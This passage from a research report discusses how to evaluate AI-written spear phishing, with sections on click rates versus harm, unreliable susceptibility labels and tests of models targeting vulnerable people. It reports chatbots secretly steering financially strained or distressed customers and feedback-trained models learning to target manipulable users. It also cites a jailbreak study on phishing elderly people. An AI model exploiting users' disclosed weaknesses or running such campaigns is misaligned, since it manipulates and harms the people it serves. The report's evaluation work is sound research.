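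Surveys do have the advantage that the evaluator can ask the same person about several messages. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had 180 American workers supply their own job details, a coworker's first name and a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote emails to them using four increasing amounts of this information. With each extra level, the odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28%. Because participants supplied the facts, errors in web research couldn't affect the result, so the study comes close to testing tailoring alone. It still measured intentions, and participants knew that every email was simulated phishing. Francia and colleagues decided against a field trial because it would have meant sending deceptive messages about real coworkers to real workplaces. For similar reasons, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured how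 suspicious its emails looked to readers instead of how well they worked on their intended targets.

### What happens after the click

A click is a convenient outcome because a server can record it without anyone being harmed. But opening a link isn't the same as typing in a password, and a stolen password doesn't always lead to a loss. For any kind of email,

share of recipients harmed = share who click × share of those who go on to be harmed.

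The trials measured how many recipients clicked, but not how many of those who clicked would lose money. To estimate how profitable phishing would be, Heiding and colleagues therefore borrowed figures for how often visitors to legitimate commercial websites become customers (0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9%). Combined with the 54% click rate for fully automated emails, these would mean that 0.3%, 1.3% or 4.3% of recipients lost money. At that click rate and American wages, the estimated profit ranged from a loss of $11 an hour to a gain of $310, after subtracting what the phisher could have earned in an ordinary job.

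Click rates can also rank two emails in the wrong order. Suppose 10.4% of people click on a tailored conference invitation and 2% of those give away a password, while 5.9% click on a generic password reset and 5% of those do. The invitation would catch 0.21% of recipients and the password reset 0.30%. The 2% and 5% are invented, but a difference in that direction is plausible, because someone who opens a password-reset link already expects to type in a password, whereas someone who opens a conference invitation may only be curious. In a survey that very few of the university employees answered, curiosity was the strongest motive for clicking on the AI's personalised emails. About 13% of the participants in the study by Kim and colleagues said they would open a link in a search-assisted email whose authenticity they doubted.

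The trials also leave out some of the obstacles a real attacker would face. Czybik and colleagues had the university's spam filter let all their emails through. The filter would have flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails, so the exemption probably made little difference at first. Later in a real campaign, the security team would block a sender once somebody reported an email. The warning before the trial had the opposite effect, making the emails less likely to succeed because staff were more suspicious than usual.

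A single email is also a poor model of scams that depend on repeated contact. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of romance-baiting operations and concluded that structured conversation makes up 87% of the work. Their week of conversation, which ended with a request to install an app, is closer to that kind of fraud than a click on an email is. For phishing, an evaluator could measure something closer to real harm by giving each volunteer a dummy account and recording whether they enter its password.

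### Labels for susceptibility

If a man clicks on a fake conference invitation, the evaluator knows that this email worked on him that day, but not whether he is susceptible in general. He might have ignored a fake message from his bank, or the same invitation a week later. As with persuasion, nobody can see how he would have responded to a different message.

Chance alone makes a single response a poor label. Suppose Anna would click on 30% of phishing emails and Ben on 10%. If each receives one, there is a 27% chance that only Anna clicks, a 7% chance that only Ben does, and a 66% chance that they respond in the same way, which doesn't show who is more susceptible. Sending each of them 50 emails would show the difference, but by then both would probably have noticed the test.

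Evaluators often assume that certain groups are vulnerable instead of testing whether they are. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 senior volunteers, 12 of whom clicked. The trial had no younger comparison group, so it doesn't show that older people are more susceptible.

Research on mental health gives reason for caution about another shortcut, which is to look for people who have publicly described themselves as vulnerable. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) trained four programs to recognise people with schizophrenia from their posts, each using labels from a different source. They then tested all four on the same 20 clinically diagnosed patients and 9 healthy people.

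The table gives each program's AUC, which is the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen person with the label above a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Label used for training | People with the label | AUC on similar data | AUC on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a schizophrenia support organisation on Twitter | 861 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Says on Twitter that they have a diagnosis | 412 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
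| Says so, and clinicians find it credible | 153 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 68 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The program trained on followers of a support organisation performed best on its own kind of data but worst on patients. Such followers can include carers, clinicians and campaigners, so the program had learned to recognise people who talk about mental health. It flagged a healthy person who used phrases like "mental screenshot" and missed a patient who swore a lot. Even the program trained on labels that clinicians had checked missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies.

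With only 29 people in the test, the individual figures are imprecise. The 0.38 has a 95% interval of very roughly 0.15 to 0.61, so that program may have done no better than chance. Bad labels may not be the only cause of the drop. The first three programs were trained on Twitter posts, while 99% of the posts by patients and healthy participants came from Facebook. The researchers checked that the language on the two sites was similar, but only the program trained on patients' posts had the same mixture of sites in its training data as in the test. The safest conclusion is that success on self-declared cases did not guarantee success on diagnosed ones.

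*Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* points out that people who announce a diagnosis may also post more about it, so a program can score well by detecting posts about the diagnosis. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) still uses self-reported diagnoses of autism and ADHD as labels, and lists the lack of clinical verification among its limitations.

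Labels for susceptibility to fraud would be harder to get. A psychiatrist can examine a patient and make a diagnosis, but no comparable examination can show whether someone will believe a scammer next month. People who post about losing money to a scam have realised what happened and are willing to say so. A model trained to find more people like them would learn little about victims who are too ashamed to talk or who still think their investment is real.

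### Recent tests of choosing and exploiting the vulnerable

The tests from 2025 and 2026 that come closest to measuring this ability all lack sound labels for susceptibility. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) suggests that an attacker could use a model to read a victim's messages and pick out the contacts most susceptible to phishing. The paper lists this among the attacks for which a realistic and ethical test wasn't easy to find.

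Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested something narrower: whether a company's chatbot exploits a weakness that a customer mentions. They first recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended, such as a refund over a voucher, and then secretly instructed the model to promote the other one. The customer's message contained either a vulnerable sentence, such as one saying that money was extremely tight, or a matched sentence saying the opposite. Two other models judged whether each reply used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to take the promoted option. The measure of targeting was

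(increase in exploitation after the instruction, vulnerable customers) − (the same increase, matched customers).

Subtracting the second increase removes any effect of the instruction unrelated to vulnerability. Across nine open models, the remaining difference was 10.4 percentage points for money trouble and 6.7 for distress. For customers who said they didn't understand the subject, it was −3.4 points, so the models exploited that admission less than a claim to be well informed.

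This is good evidence that models will use a disclosed weakness against a customer. But the customers were invented, and the researchers decided in advance which sentences marked a customer as vulnerable. The test doesn't show whether real people short of money are easier to sway, or whether a model could find them without being told. Jiang and colleagues also cite Williams and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained on user feedback learned to target the users most open to manipulation. Those users were simulated, so their openness to manipulation was part of the test's design.

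An evaluator does not need to label individuals to test whether a model can choose susceptible targets. Suppose 5,000 volunteers agree to receive staged messages, and a model reads their public posts and picks the 500 it considers most susceptible. The evaluator sends the same harmless message to those 500 and to 500 others drawn at random. If 15% of the chosen group respond and 5% of the random group do, the model can choose targets for that message, even though nobody knows which individuals it judged correctly. A second message on an unrelated subject would help show whether the model had found generally susceptible people or only people interested in the first subject. The evaluator should also try a simple rule, such as picking the volunteers who post most often, because a model that did no better would only have found people who spend a lot of time online.
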